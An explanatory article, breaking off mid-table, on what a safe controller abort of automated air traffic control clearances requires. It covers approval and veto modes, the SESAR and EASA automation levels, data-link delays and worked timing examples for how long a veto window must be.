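# What a safe human override of automated air traffic control requires

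## How air traffic control works and what machines may do in it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers in towers and control centres watch the aircraft in their area and tell pilots when to climb, turn, slow down or call the next controller on another frequency. Each instruction or permission is called a clearance. Software has long helped controllers see the traffic and notice trouble early. Developers are now working on software that chooses the clearance itself and, eventually, software that sends it unless somebody objects.

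A controller who works with such a system needs to be able to abort a machine-proposed action, which means stopping it before it starts or while it is under way. An override replaces the action with the controller's own decision, and often begins with an abort. Both have to fit into the fixed structure of the controller's job, which is easiest to understand in upper airspace, where airliners cruise.

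### One clearance from start to finish

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with a floor, a ceiling and sides. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes a simulator for training and testing AI controllers, treats sectors as the basic units of a controller's responsibility. In quiet periods a centre merges several sectors into one group. A single tactical controller, who talks to the aircraft, normally runs each group, often with the support of a planning controller, who arranges with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. The simulator reproduces the airspace of London Area Control, which runs from flight level 195 to flight level 660 (Keane, Pepper, Burr and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*). A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, measured against a pressure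 setting that all aircraft share, so this range is 19,500 to 66,000 feet.

The controller's first duty inside the sector is to maintain the separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow between two aircraft. In radar-controlled upper airspace, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a pair of aircraft needs only one of the two. An airliner at 450 knots covers 5 nautical miles in 40 seconds.

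The controller's main instrument is a map-like display that shows each aircraft as a symbol, with a label giving its callsign, level and speed. Each symbol is linked to a record. In the digital twin, this record holds the aircraft's physical state (altitude, position, heading and airspeed) and its operational details (callsign, clearances in force, intent and controlling sector). Software that predicts the aircraft's path depends on the operational details. If a controller gives a clearance by radio and nobody enters it, the software starts its prediction from the wrong plan.

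Suppose two airliners are flying level at flight level 340 on routes that cross ahead. If neither changes anything, they will pass 3 miles apart. That predicted breach of the separation minimum is a conflict. The controller may spot it by eye, or a conflict detection tool may mark the pair on the display. The controller could turn one aircraft behind the other or change the level of one of them. Some centres have a "what if" probe, which lets the controller test a clearance in software before issuing it. Say the controller decides to send the second aircraft down to flight level 320, after checking that the level is clear and that the descent won't cause trouble in the next sector.

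Most clearances still go out by voice. The controller speaks the callsign and the new level, the pilot repeats them, and the controller listens for mistakes. The alternative is data link, which shows the clearance as text on a cockpit screen for the pilot to accept or refuse. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), European centres can send simple clearances this way in upper airspace, but pilots cannot load them directly into the aircraft's flight systems. So in either case, a pilot has to set the new level on the autopilot panel before the aircraft changes level.

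After sending the message, the controller must still monitor this conflict, because a slow descent or a misheard level can make a good plan fail. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI controllers against a regulated list of performance criteria. These require a controller to select a separation method, issue clearances that resolve the conflict, monitor how the aircraft carry them out, and adjust when necessary.

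Software in air traffic control acts by sending a clearance, which the crew then carries out. A controller who wants to stop a descent may therefore have to intervene after the software has chosen the clearance but before it sends it, after it sends the clearance but before the crew responds, or once the aircraft is already descending. The controller must do something different at each stage.

### The warning systems underneath

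Two further systems monitor for cases where all of this has failed. Both would also be running when a machine chose the clearance, and one of them can take the decision away from the controller.

The ground system, the short-term conflict alert, compares the tracks of every pair of aircraft and warns the controller when the distance between them has fallen below a set minimum or soon will. The look-ahead is usually two minutes, according to the article *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)*, and the warning appears on the radar display, in some centres with a sound. The controller must then assess the situation and act at once. SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that when tuning the alert, designers must limit false alerts while still warning of real conflicts in time, which is hardest near airports, where aircraft turn often and fly closer together.

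A newer version also uses the level that the crew has selected in the cockpit, which the aircraft transmits automatically. SESAR Joint Undertaking explains that this can reveal an unsafe clearance, or a pilot's mishearing of a safe one, before the aircraft begins to climb or descend. There is no obvious reason it would work less well on a clearance composed by software. But it can catch an error only after the clearance has been sent and the crew has selected the level.

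The cockpit system is the airborne collision avoidance system, ACAS, whose best-known version is TCAS. *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), published by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, describes it as independent of ground systems, the autopilot and the navigation equipment. Its only purpose is to prevent collisions, and it gives no warning when two aircraft merely breach the separation minimum. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. A resolution advisory gives them instructions for changing or holding their vertical speed, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. ACAS takes no account of the clearance or the pilot's intentions (Drozdowski, *TCAS and STCA*, 2007).

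The two alerts have different legal effects. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), the crew must still obey the controller after a traffic advisory, and only a resolution advisory authorises them to leave their clearance. Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During that time the controller is also no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre directly affects.

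EUROCONTROL (2007) reconstructed an event that illustrates all of this. An Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737 came into conflict around flight levels 330 and 340. The ground alert went off, and the controller issued instructions. Then the cockpit systems issued advisories for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews followed and reported them, and the controller acknowledged the reports and gave no further instruction. The aircraft passed 1.6 nautical miles apart with 1,080 feet between them vertically.

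So there is a period when a controller would be wrong to press an abort button and send a correcting clearance. A machine that issues clearances by itself would presumably have to be designed not to send one during that period either.

### Four functions, and the two that an abort can reach

"Automation" covers a lot of different software, and most of it gives a controller nothing to stop. The usual way of dividing it comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser degree:

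- gathering information, such as tracking aircraft by radar;
- analysing it, such as predicting that two tracks will come too close;
- choosing an action, such as picking flight level 320 for the second aircraft;
- carrying it out, such as sending the clearance.

Current European systems perform much of the first function and some of the second. If a conflict detection tool wrongly marks a pair of aircraft, the controller can disregard it without affecting any aircraft. There is nothing to abort until software has selected an action, so an abort applies only to the third and fourth functions. The controller can stop the machine at the third by rejecting its choice before anything is sent from the control centre, and at the fourth by interrupting or reversing an action that has begun.

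The first two functions still matter to an abort. A wrong position or a missing clearance in the data leads to a wrong choice later, and the controller who has to catch that choice may be using a display based on the same data.

### Approval mode and veto mode

Designers can connect the third function to the fourth in two ways. In approval mode, the machine acts only after the controller accepts its proposal. In veto mode, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the controller objects. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the start of the action.

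In the earlier example of two aircraft at flight level 340, suppose software proposes the descent to 320 while the controller is on the radio with a different flight and doesn't look at the proposal for forty seconds. In approval mode, the proposal is still waiting when the controller looks back, and the conflict is forty seconds closer. In veto mode with a thirty-second window, the clearance has already been sent. If the clearance was good, the software has saved the controller some work. But if the controller had just told a third aircraft by radio to climb to 320 and had not yet entered it, the software has resolved one conflict by creating another. The controller was the one person who knew enough to veto the clearance, but was too busy on the radio to do so.

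If the controller doesn't respond, the computer does nothing in approval mode but carries out its suggestion in veto mode. Neither mode is safe in every case, since a wrong action and an unsolved conflict are both dangerous. On the ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use for choosing and acting, approval mode is step five, where the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves, and veto mode is step six, where the human has a limited time to veto it.

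The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel's report requested by the US Federal Aviation Administration, set its limit on automation at roughly that step. The panel accepted a high level of automation in choosing actions for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. Veto mode exceeds that limit, but approval mode appears to fit within it, because the panel rated the carrying out of actions on a separate scale with only two settings, manual and automatic.

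### The European scales

Two European bodies have since turned these ideas into scales: SESAR, the European Union's public-private programme for modernising air traffic management, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation safety regulator.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* numbers its levels of automation from 0 to 4 and names the human's role at each level from 1 up. At level 1, the enhanced decision-maker picks from options the software offers. At level 2, the director accepts or replaces the single best solution the software can find, and the machine then carries out the result. At level 3, the supervisor decides which aircraft the automation should guide and overrides it when it lacks some operational understanding. At level 4, the safeguarder oversees a system that runs by itself within a predefined scope and requests supervision when it is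 about to leave that scope. SESAR hopes to reach level 4 in some phases of flight by 2045.

EASA classifies AI systems across all of aviation, cockpits included. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA builds its levels on authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. By that definition a machine in approval mode has no authority over the clearance, and a machine in veto mode has some. EASA then describes four grades of human oversight over automatic functions:

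- *directed* (level 2A): the human can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action;
- *supervised* (level 2B): the human can still intervene in every action, but the machine takes some decisions in relative independence;
- *safeguarded* (level 3A): the human can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert;
- *non-supervised* (level 3B): no human is involved.

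At the levels below these, 1A and 1B, the software supports the human's perception or choice. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, also lists a level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. SESAR's level 0 is different and corresponds to EASA's 1A.

The table follows the correspondence that SESAR gives for automation that uses AI.

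| SESAR level and human role | EASA AI level | Who decides | Who acts | What the human can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | 0: information only | Human | Human | No machine action to stop |
| 0: low automation | 1A: augmentation | Human | Human, with or without software support | No machine-chosen action to stop; the human can disregard the information |
| 1: enhanced decision-maker | 1B: assistance | Human, from options the machine offers | Human, with or without software support | No machine-chosen action to stop; the human can reject every option |
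| 2: director | 2A: cooperation | Human, who accepts or replaces the machine's solution | Machine | Every decision and every action |
| 3: supervisor | 2B: collaboration | Machine, under supervision | Machine | Every action |
| 4: safeguarder | 3A: safeguarded automation | Machine, within a set scope | Machine, without announcing it | Selected decisions and actions, when safety or security requires it and after an alert |
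| No equivalent | 3B: non-supervised automation | Machine | Machine | Nothing |

The categories in each row of the table match only roughly. SESAR's level 2 is approval mode almost by definition. EASA's 2A is broader because it also includes systems that decide by themselves, as long as the human can overrule them. EASA's example is an automatic landing that the pilot can break off. SESAR's level 3 resembles veto mode, but its definition requires only that the human can override the machine, not that the machine announce an action beforehand. A system with no veto window, in which the controller can only countermand a clearance already sent, would therefore seem to qualify.

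The scales also measure different things. A SESAR level can change during a shift, and any human intervention at level 4 returns the system to level 3. An EASA level is fixed. It reflects the most the system can do and determines which of the agency's safety objectives the developer has to meet. EASA is still developing its guidance for the top level, and in June 2026 it opened a draft for comment that explores operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

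The boundary between EASA's levels 2 and 3 matters most for an abort control. EASA makes the human's ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" for level 2, and tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt. A developer who claims level 2 is therefore also claiming that the abort works. If controllers can't in practice see an action coming or stop it, the developer has a weak case for level 2.

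## Why an abort control is asked for before more autonomy

If a control centre kept its software in approval mode permanently, every action would have to wait for a person, and controllers are already stretched. The European network handled 11.1 million flights in 2019 with 17.5 million minutes of en-route delay, according to EUROCONTROL's *The FLY AI Report* (2020). The United States has around 11,000 controllers and wants 12,563, as TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reported in September 2026. Software that acts without waiting for approval might let the same staff handle more aircraft, which creates steady pressure to move towards veto mode.

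The argument for having an abort control first goes like this:

1. The machine lacks some of what the controller knows.
2. In approval mode, the controller can use that knowledge to reject a bad clearance before it goes out. Veto mode removes that step.
3. The controller is still responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.
4. So a dependable way to stop the machine must exist before the approval step goes.

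Some of these steps are firmer than others.

### What the controller knows and the machine doesn't

SESAR's definition of level 3 already assumes that the machine lacks some of the information the controller has. In the earlier example, the missing fact was a climb that the controller had given by radio but not yet entered. The machine could also lack a pilot's report of turbulence at some level, or information from a phone call about a military area that is about to open.

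Gaps like these can close. SESAR Joint Undertaking expects automatic speech recognition to be in use by 2035, and it expects voice to no longer be the main means of communication by 2045. Software with a transcript of the radio would have had the climb in its data. The gap may also narrow because controllers know less about local traffic. SESAR expects them to cover wider areas, with their competence tied to operating the system rather than to particular sectors. A controller who works that way will probably know less about local traffic patterns than one who has spent ten years on one sector.

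That leaves the situations nobody designed for, on which IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, rests its case. Its *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) argues that surprises are a permanent feature of a system as complex as aviation, that people are adaptable in a way automation is not, and that eliminating human operators is "simply not feasible". IFATCA has an obvious stake in that conclusion and argues more from theory than from data. Still, it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that controllers will sometimes face something the software's developers never imagined. That claim does not establish whether a controller would recognise such a case within a thirty-second veto window.

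EUROCONTROL's FLY AI report points out that two controllers can have different strategies for solving the same conflict. A controller may therefore object to a machine's clearance because it is dangerous, or merely because they would have done something else, and an abort control works equally well in either case.

### How much the approval step was catching

The argument assumes that approval catches errors. If controllers accept proposals without really checking them, removing the approval step loses little. How well people check machines has to be measured, but simple arithmetic shows what depends on it.

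Suppose software at a large centre selects N clearances a day, a fraction e of them dangerous, and the controllers catch a fraction c of the dangerous ones. The number of dangerous clearances that reach aircraft is then

N × e × (1 − c).

In an invented example, a system produces 5,000 clearances a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes five a day. If controllers in approval mode catch 80% of the dangerous ones, one goes out each day. If the catch rate falls to 40% in veto mode, because some clearances go out while the controller is busy with something else, three go out. To return to one a day, the developers would have to cut the error rate to one in 3,000, or the catch rate would have to return to 80%.

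An abort control, with its display and warning time, is meant to raise the catch rate, while making the machine more reliable lowers the error rate. Much of the disagreement about human override is over which of the two to depend on. The calculation leaves out the time that veto mode saves on good clearances.

With the same controllers and the same display, the catch rate is unlikely to be higher in veto mode than in approval mode, because only approval mode requires controllers to respond to every proposal. So if approval turns out to be a weak check, a veto is likely to be even weaker.

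### Responsibility, and why the order matters

US and UK aviation officials say that controllers will stay in charge. The US Federal Aviation Administration's fact sheet on its new planning software, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Interacting With Automation*, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority likewise expects controllers to keep a central position of operational authority as technology takes a larger role, and concludes that people and machines will need new ways to work together safely.

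It seems fair that controllers who are held responsible for what the machine does should be able to stop it, but this doesn't show that an abort control makes anyone safer. A government could also remove the unfairness by making someone else responsible. In the FLY AI report, EUROCONTROL expects some responsibility for safety to shift to suppliers, and recommends considering whether liability rules should change for companies whose software makes high-level decisions that controllers or pilots normally make. This argument for an abort control therefore holds only while controllers remain responsible.

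The abort control comes first because, once the approval step goes, stopping the machine is the only way left for a controller to keep a bad clearance from reaching an aircraft. If the abort doesn't work, the centre will then find out with live traffic, and it is much safer to find out in approval mode. Every proposal that a controller rejects for a good reason in approval mode is one that somebody would have had to catch in veto mode. A centre could log these rejections, note how long each one took, and work out how many would have come too late for a thirty-second window. This record is harder to collect after the switch, because by then the clearances have gone out.

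### Where the demand comes from

The National Research Council panel of 1998, the oldest of the sources, comes closest to making the full argument. Besides its limit on automation for risky tasks, the panel set conditions for any design that went further. The design must prevent controllers from losing their vigilance, awareness of the situation, skills and teamwork. It must also counteract complacency, allow recovery from failure, and provide a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft lose separation.

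An abort control could help meet these conditions but would not be enough alone. A controller who has lost track of the traffic can press a button and still not know what to do next. The panel also advised that where automation plays a large part in choosing an action, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice. This bears on approval mode, because a controller has to read a clearance to speak it but can click "accept" without reading it.

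The comparison with a pilot comes from EUROCONTROL's *A European perspective on artificial intelligence in aviation/ATM* (2020), a short position paper published alongside the FLY AI report. EUROCONTROL observes that current safety-critical systems respond in ways that people can understand and reproduce, which allows for clear procedures. During a landing, for example, the pilot can abort at any stage until touchdown by starting a go-around (climbing away instead of landing), and "remains the one making the decision".

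EUROCONTROL uses the go-around example to describe current aviation, and does not ask for a foolproof abort interface for controllers. The comparison is still useful, partly because of how the two cases differ. Every pilot knows the last moment for a go-around, one crew carries it out on one aircraft and, most importantly, it leads to a known and practised manoeuvre. But when a controller cancels a machine's clearance to descend, the two airliners at flight level 340 are still converging, and somebody has to find another solution in less time. To have the pilot's freedom to abort, controllers would also need a known and practised way to proceed afterwards, which is much harder to provide in a sector full of traffic.

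The FLY AI report comes closer to stating a requirement. In its chapter on people and machines working together, EUROCONTROL holds that operators must keep enough core skill to take back control safely if they judge the AI to be wrong or if it fails. They also need to understand what the AI is doing and what it could get wrong. EUROCONTROL calls for fall-back modes for human intervention, but warns that these could cause considerable delay or extra environmental impact. This matters for an abort because a controller who knows that taking over will delay forty flights has a reason to hesitate. The chapter doesn't specify an abort control.

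IFATCA's position only partly supports the demand for an abort control. It insists that controllers stay in control, and worries that uncertainties introduced by machine learning will reduce human control. But it also objects to the expectation that controllers will move from controlling traffic to monitoring or managing it. It cites the psychologist Paul Fitts, who argued in 1951 that human tasks in air traffic control should be active rather than passive. It also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation, which argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human's contribution becomes. A controller who only waits to press a veto button has the kind of passive job IFATCA wants to avoid. IFATCA would rather involve controllers in designing the technology so that they stay active in the work, and adding an abort control to a finished autonomous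 system would not satisfy it.

The political statement closest to the subject came from Sean Duffy, the US transport secretary, who told an AI industry dinner in September 2026 that the technology would enter the airspace in "a slow roll". Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported that its first use would be to give controllers information, such as routes around bad weather, rather than to make operational decisions independently. Duffy also distinguished these tools from the most advanced general-purpose models. In effect, he ruled out autonomy for now without setting a condition for when that should change.

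So the demand for a dependable abort before veto mode is mostly an inference. These bodies ask for recovery from failure, for the skills to take back control, or for people to remain in charge. Each of these is difficult to provide without a way to stop a machine that sends clearances by itself.

### The case that no human can be the backstop

The opposing view is that an abort control fails in the traffic where autonomy is worth having. If traffic is light enough for a controller to follow every aircraft and judge every clearance within its veto window, the controller could nearly have approved each one, and the machine has added little capacity. When traffic is heavy enough to justify the machine, the controller can't follow it, so nobody in the room knows when to press the abort button. Worse, having the button may lead designers and regulators to believe they have a safety barrier when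 they don't.

EUROCONTROL accepts much of this. In the same position paper that praises the pilot's freedom to abort, it warns that with fully autonomous systems, "the human may no longer be able to safely recover AI failures". If so, a similar freedom would be worthless to a controller. EUROCONTROL concludes that such systems would need to be more robust or have adapted contingency procedures, as any safety-critical system does today.

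In the early 2000s, Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned this view into a design called the Advanced Airspace Concept. He argued that the existing method of control could not handle twice the traffic, because a sector's capacity depends on how many aircraft one controller can keep track of. He proposed automating separation itself. A computer on the ground would look for conflicts many minutes ahead, work out conflict-free trajectories and send them to the aircraft by data link, without a controller approving each one. Controllers would deal with unusual situations, pilots' requests and aircraft without the right equipment.

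A second system, called TSAFE, replaces the controller as the safety barrier. It is separate from the main system and deliberately simpler. It checks only for conflicts a few minutes away, and if the main system has missed or caused one, TSAFE sends a short manoeuvre to separate the aircraft. The collision avoidance system in the cockpit continues to work as it does now, as a further layer below TSAFE.

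This arrangement is appealing because the failure rates of independent layers multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the main system leaves a dangerous conflict unsolved once in 10,000 times, and that the second layer misses one dangerous conflict in 1,000, a rate no controller watching a busy screen could come close to. If the layers are independent, both fail together once in 10 million times. But suppose one in every 100 of the main system's failures comes from bad data that the second layer also uses, such as a wrong altitude. Both layers then fail together in those cases, and the combined failure rate rises to about one in a million. Most of the design's safety comes from the layers' independence, so the designers would have to prove that independence as carefully as they prove the software.

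They would also have to prove that the main system is reliable. In the FLY AI report, EUROCONTROL proposes considering something like a controller's licence for software, earned through simulated and real hours in which the software meets huge numbers of faults. This would produce a record of how the software had performed, without guaranteeing that it was perfect. The software could gain more experience this way than any controller could in a lifetime, but the record would only cover the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

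This case has good replies, though they limit it more than they refute it. It concerns traffic beyond what people can follow, and a centre doesn't have to start there. The centre could introduce veto mode at today's traffic levels, or at night when a sector is quiet. A controller can then still follow the aircraft, and a working abort raises the catch rate while the machine's reliability is least certain.

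The second layer also checks for less than a controller does. It checks only whether two aircraft are getting too close, so it may pass a clearance that sends a single aircraft into a thunderstorm or a closed military area. Knowledge that exists only in the control room matters most in these cases.

The most difficult problem for the Advanced Airspace Concept is what happens when the automation stops. If a centre has accepted twice the traffic its staff can handle, they can't take it over. The centre would need either to limit traffic to what people could manage after a failure, which gives up much of the capacity gain, or to have automatic back-up good enough to carry on or thin out the traffic safely. Erzberger's design relies on automatic back-up, which may well be right in the long run. But a centre that does this no longer relies on controllers to catch individual bad clearances, and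 it should say so instead of pointing to the abort button. Controllers could still usefully intervene by taking one flight out of automatic control or by stopping new traffic from entering.

The case for requiring an abort control first is strongest when a centre moves from approval mode to veto mode while people can still follow the traffic. It weakens as traffic grows past that point. If a centre increased traffic and removed the approval step at the same time, its controllers would be unable to keep up and the automated system would have no track record.

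### How close veto mode is

In September 2026 the FAA introduced its planning software, SMART. The launch covered the three main airports around Washington and Baltimore, ahead of a wider rollout (Zawodny, 2026, *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports*). The software combines roughly 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Traffic managers plan the overall flow of flights and do not instruct individual aircraft.

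The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer that predicts traffic, finds "potential conflicts" and updates its planning recommendations through the day. In the fact sheet, these are mainly clashes between schedules, weather and the capacity of airports and airspace, rather than two aircraft about to come within 5 miles of each other. The FAA wants to settle these clashes before departure. If a manager rejects a recommendation, the likely result is delay.

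SMART is part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which comes closer to aircraft in flight because it also models local reroutes around severe weather. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), managers at the agency's national command centre will use this larger system to adjust schedules and trajectories, so people still make the changes. Before the launch, an FAA adviser called SMART a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). SMART sends no clearances, so it gives controllers nothing to veto.

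EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. In 2020 it was already using a machine-learning tool that predicts on the day how flights will reach its airspace, so that staff can plan capacity. EUROCONTROL reports that the tool has not changed the operator's role much. ARGOS, a later Maastricht project, is meant to choose the clearances themselves. The plan is for ARGOS to propose solutions to controllers first, and later to handle routine flights by itself in simple traffic, sending clearances by data link. Controllers would then need a way to stop it.

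For Europe as a whole, SESAR Joint Undertaking gives dates. The table puts them beside the individual systems.

| System or target | Informs, proposes or acts | On what |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, United States, from September 2026 | Informs and proposes | Routes and departure times, before take-off |
| Maastricht traffic prediction, in operation by 2020 | Informs | Expected traffic on the day |
| ARGOS, Maastricht | Designed to propose, and later to act | Clearances in upper airspace |
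| SESAR target for 2030: level 0 | Informs | Traffic and predicted conflicts |
| SESAR target for 2035: level 2 | Proposes, then acts once the controller accepts | Solutions to conflicts |
| SESAR target for 2045: level 4 in some phases of flight | Acts | All routine control within a set scope |

The roadmap has no date for level 3, the level closest to veto mode, when controllers would depend most on an abort control. Level 3 would fall somewhere between approval mode in 2035 and largely autonomous operation in some phases of flight in 2045. SESAR expects platforms designed for level 2 and above to be well advanced by 2030, so developers may decide how an abort works several years before any controller needs one.

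## When an action can still be stopped, and how much time there is

Depending on when it comes, a controller's objection may delete one line on a screen or put an airliner through a second manoeuvre. In the earlier example of two airliners at flight level 340, software has picked a descent to flight level 320 for one of them and will send the instruction by data link unless the controller objects. The descent then passes through seven states.

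| State | What has happened | What an abort does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The software has chosen the descent | Rejects it | The conflict is still unsolved |
| Announced | The controller can see what will go out, and when | Cancels it | The same, with less time left |
| Pending | The message is ready and waiting for its sending time | Cancels it, if the control still works this late | The same, with less time again |
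| Sent | The message has left, and the crew has not answered | Replaces it with a second clearance | A radio call, and uncertainty about what the crew will do |
| Accepted | The crew has agreed and is setting the new level | Replaces it with a second clearance | A radio call, and a crew that has to undo its own work |
| Being flown | The aircraft is descending | Starts a new manoeuvre | A fresh conflict check and another wait for the pilot |
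| Complete | The aircraft is level at 320 | Nothing is left to abort | Any change is an ordinary new clearance |

The commit point falls between "pending" and "sent". After it, nobody can cancel the action, and the only option is to counter it with a new one. Aborting the action before that point only loses time, and the crew never learns of it.

Designers need to know exactly where the commit point is. Once the message has entered the data link network, it cannot be recalled, even if no pilot will read it for another minute. A cancel button that stays lit until the crew answers would therefore wrongly suggest that the message can still be stopped.

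### After the message has gone

The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* requires US controllers to use voice when they override a clearance that the crew has received but neither accepted nor refused. If the clearance had several parts, the controller must restate all of it. The controller may cancel the original message on the ground system only after the pilot has acknowledged the replacement. If the controller cancelled first, the entry would disappear from the control centre while the crew could still read the clearance and act on it.

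*Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, explains that only one exchange of each type, such as level or speed, can be open with an aircraft at a time. If software sends a wrong level, it can't send the right one by data link until the crew answers the first message. Until then, a controller has to make the correction by radio. For a climb, the article gives the phrase "disregard CPDLC climb message", followed by the right clearance.

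How quickly a crew will answer is hard to predict. According to SKYbrary, a voice reply usually comes within a few seconds, but a data link reply can take up to several minutes, so controllers should use data link only for messages that aren't time-critical. The trade news site FlightGlobal reported that the average exchange took 49 seconds in early trials at Maastricht. That figure is more than twenty years old, and current systems may well be quicker.

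The delay can make a safe clearance unsafe. *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* describes an aircraft that has to descend from flight level 350 to 250 at 2,000 feet a minute or more, across the path of another aircraft. The two stay apart if the crew starts down as soon as the message arrives, but if the crew starts two minutes later, the same rate of descent may not be enough to keep them apart.

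While the controller waits, the airspace for both possibilities must be protected. Under the oceanic rules in the FAA's *Data Link Communications*, a controller who is unsure whether a clearance reached the aircraft must keep its airspace clear until the crew responds. For the descent to 320, that means keeping other traffic away from flight level 340 and everything down to 320. An abort at this stage therefore takes up more airspace than leaving the aircraft alone or letting it descend.

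In at least one extreme case, clearances queued in the Iridium satellite network and reached aircraft hours later, when they no longer applied, and some delayed messages went to the wrong flight (FlightGlobal covered the warnings that followed). The pilots' federation IFALPA noted that crews had no way to see when a message had been sent. Iridium's fault has since been fixed, but a controller who gives up on an unanswered message still hasn't cancelled it.

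Stopping an aircraft that is already descending is even harder. *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) covers about 830,000 clearances from 13 weeks of Swedish traffic. Aircraft began to respond 20.5 seconds after the clearance on average, excluding delays of more than 90 seconds, and descents averaged around 2,600 feet a minute. At that rate, an aircraft told to level off may lose nearly 900 feet, most of a vertical separation minimum, before it begins to respond.

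Crews probably react faster when the controller sounds urgent. In an earlier experiment that Wüstenbecker and colleagues cite, pilots responded to high-priority conflict warnings from onboard equipment in under 8 seconds. Even with a response that fast, the aircraft would lose more than 300 feet.

A controller who stops a descent also has to assign the aircraft a level. Sending it back to flight level 340 brings back the original conflict, and another aircraft may be at 330. The "abort" is therefore a new clearance and needs its own conflict check. Sometimes it is safest to let a bad descent finish and move the other aircraft.

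### How long the veto window has to be

All of this makes the time before the commit point very valuable. For a veto to be usable, the window has to satisfy a simple condition:

veto window ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system delay

In the example, the controller has to notice the new item, understand which aircraft it concerns and where that aircraft will go, and decide that the descent is wrong, perhaps by remembering a climb instruction given by radio a minute earlier. The controller then acts by clicking or pressing a key. System delay is the time the announcement takes to appear on the display plus the time the system needs to hold back the message. If all of this takes longer than the window, the controller has a formal veto but cannot use it in time.

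The nearest measurements come from conflict alerts. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, by Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, reviews 1992 simulator tests in which the FAA timed controllers from the start of an alert to the spoken clearance. Typical times were 12 to 18 seconds, and the slowest 5% took around 30 seconds or more. Those times combine the human terms and probably overstate the last one, since clicking "cancel" is quicker than speaking a clearance. But the tested controllers had an alert to catch their attention and a tool built to advise them on resolutions, and a controller judging a routine-looking announcement might be slower to notice a problem. Krauth and colleagues add that recordings of real traffic can't fill the gap, because they don't show when a controller spots a conflict.

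The veto window must be long enough to meet the condition, but short enough that a controller who vetoes a solution still has time to resolve the traffic conflict.

### Two jets head-on

Suppose two jets are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. From 40 miles apart, they reach the 5-mile separation minimum in 140 seconds.

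At 40 miles, the software announces a solution that the controller can see is wrong. Other traffic occupies the levels above and below, so the controller decides to turn one of the jets 30 degrees instead. How late can the controller abort the software's solution and still have time for the turn to work?

If one jet could turn instantly through an angle θ when the two were a distance d apart, they would pass d × sin(θ/2) from each other. For a 30-degree turn to give 5 miles, the jet has to turn when they are 5 ÷ sin 15°, or 19.3 miles, apart. Wüstenbecker and colleagues found that aircraft usually completed a heading change within 50 seconds of the clearance, and that about 20 seconds passed before the turn started, which leaves 30 seconds for the turn itself. A steady 30-second turn has about the same effect as an instant turn made halfway through it, so the crew has to begin 15 seconds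 earlier, when the jets are 23 miles apart. They reach that distance 68 seconds after the announcement.

So the turn alone uses up 72 of the 140 seconds. Turning takes 30 seconds, and the aircraft then needs more time on its new heading to move out of the way.

The next delays are the time to send the message and the time the pilot takes to act on it. Krauth and colleagues recorded a real conflict in the Maastricht centre's airspace in September 2025. The controller told a Ryanair flight to turn right, the pilot read the instruction back 3 seconds later, and the turn began 22 seconds after the instruction, which is close to the Swedish average. For safety assessments, the International Civil Aviation Organization has historically assumed a more cautious 30 seconds for the pilot's reaction to a critical instruction. The table's typical case uses the Maastricht times. Its slow case allows 30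 seconds for the controller, 3 seconds for the message and 30 seconds for the pilot.

| Seconds after the announcement at 40 miles | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| The turn must begin | 68 | 68 |
| Less: message and pilot | 22 | 33 |
| The controller must start speaking | 46 | 35 |
| Less: controller working out the replacement | 15 | 30 |
| Last useful moment to abort | 31 | 5 |

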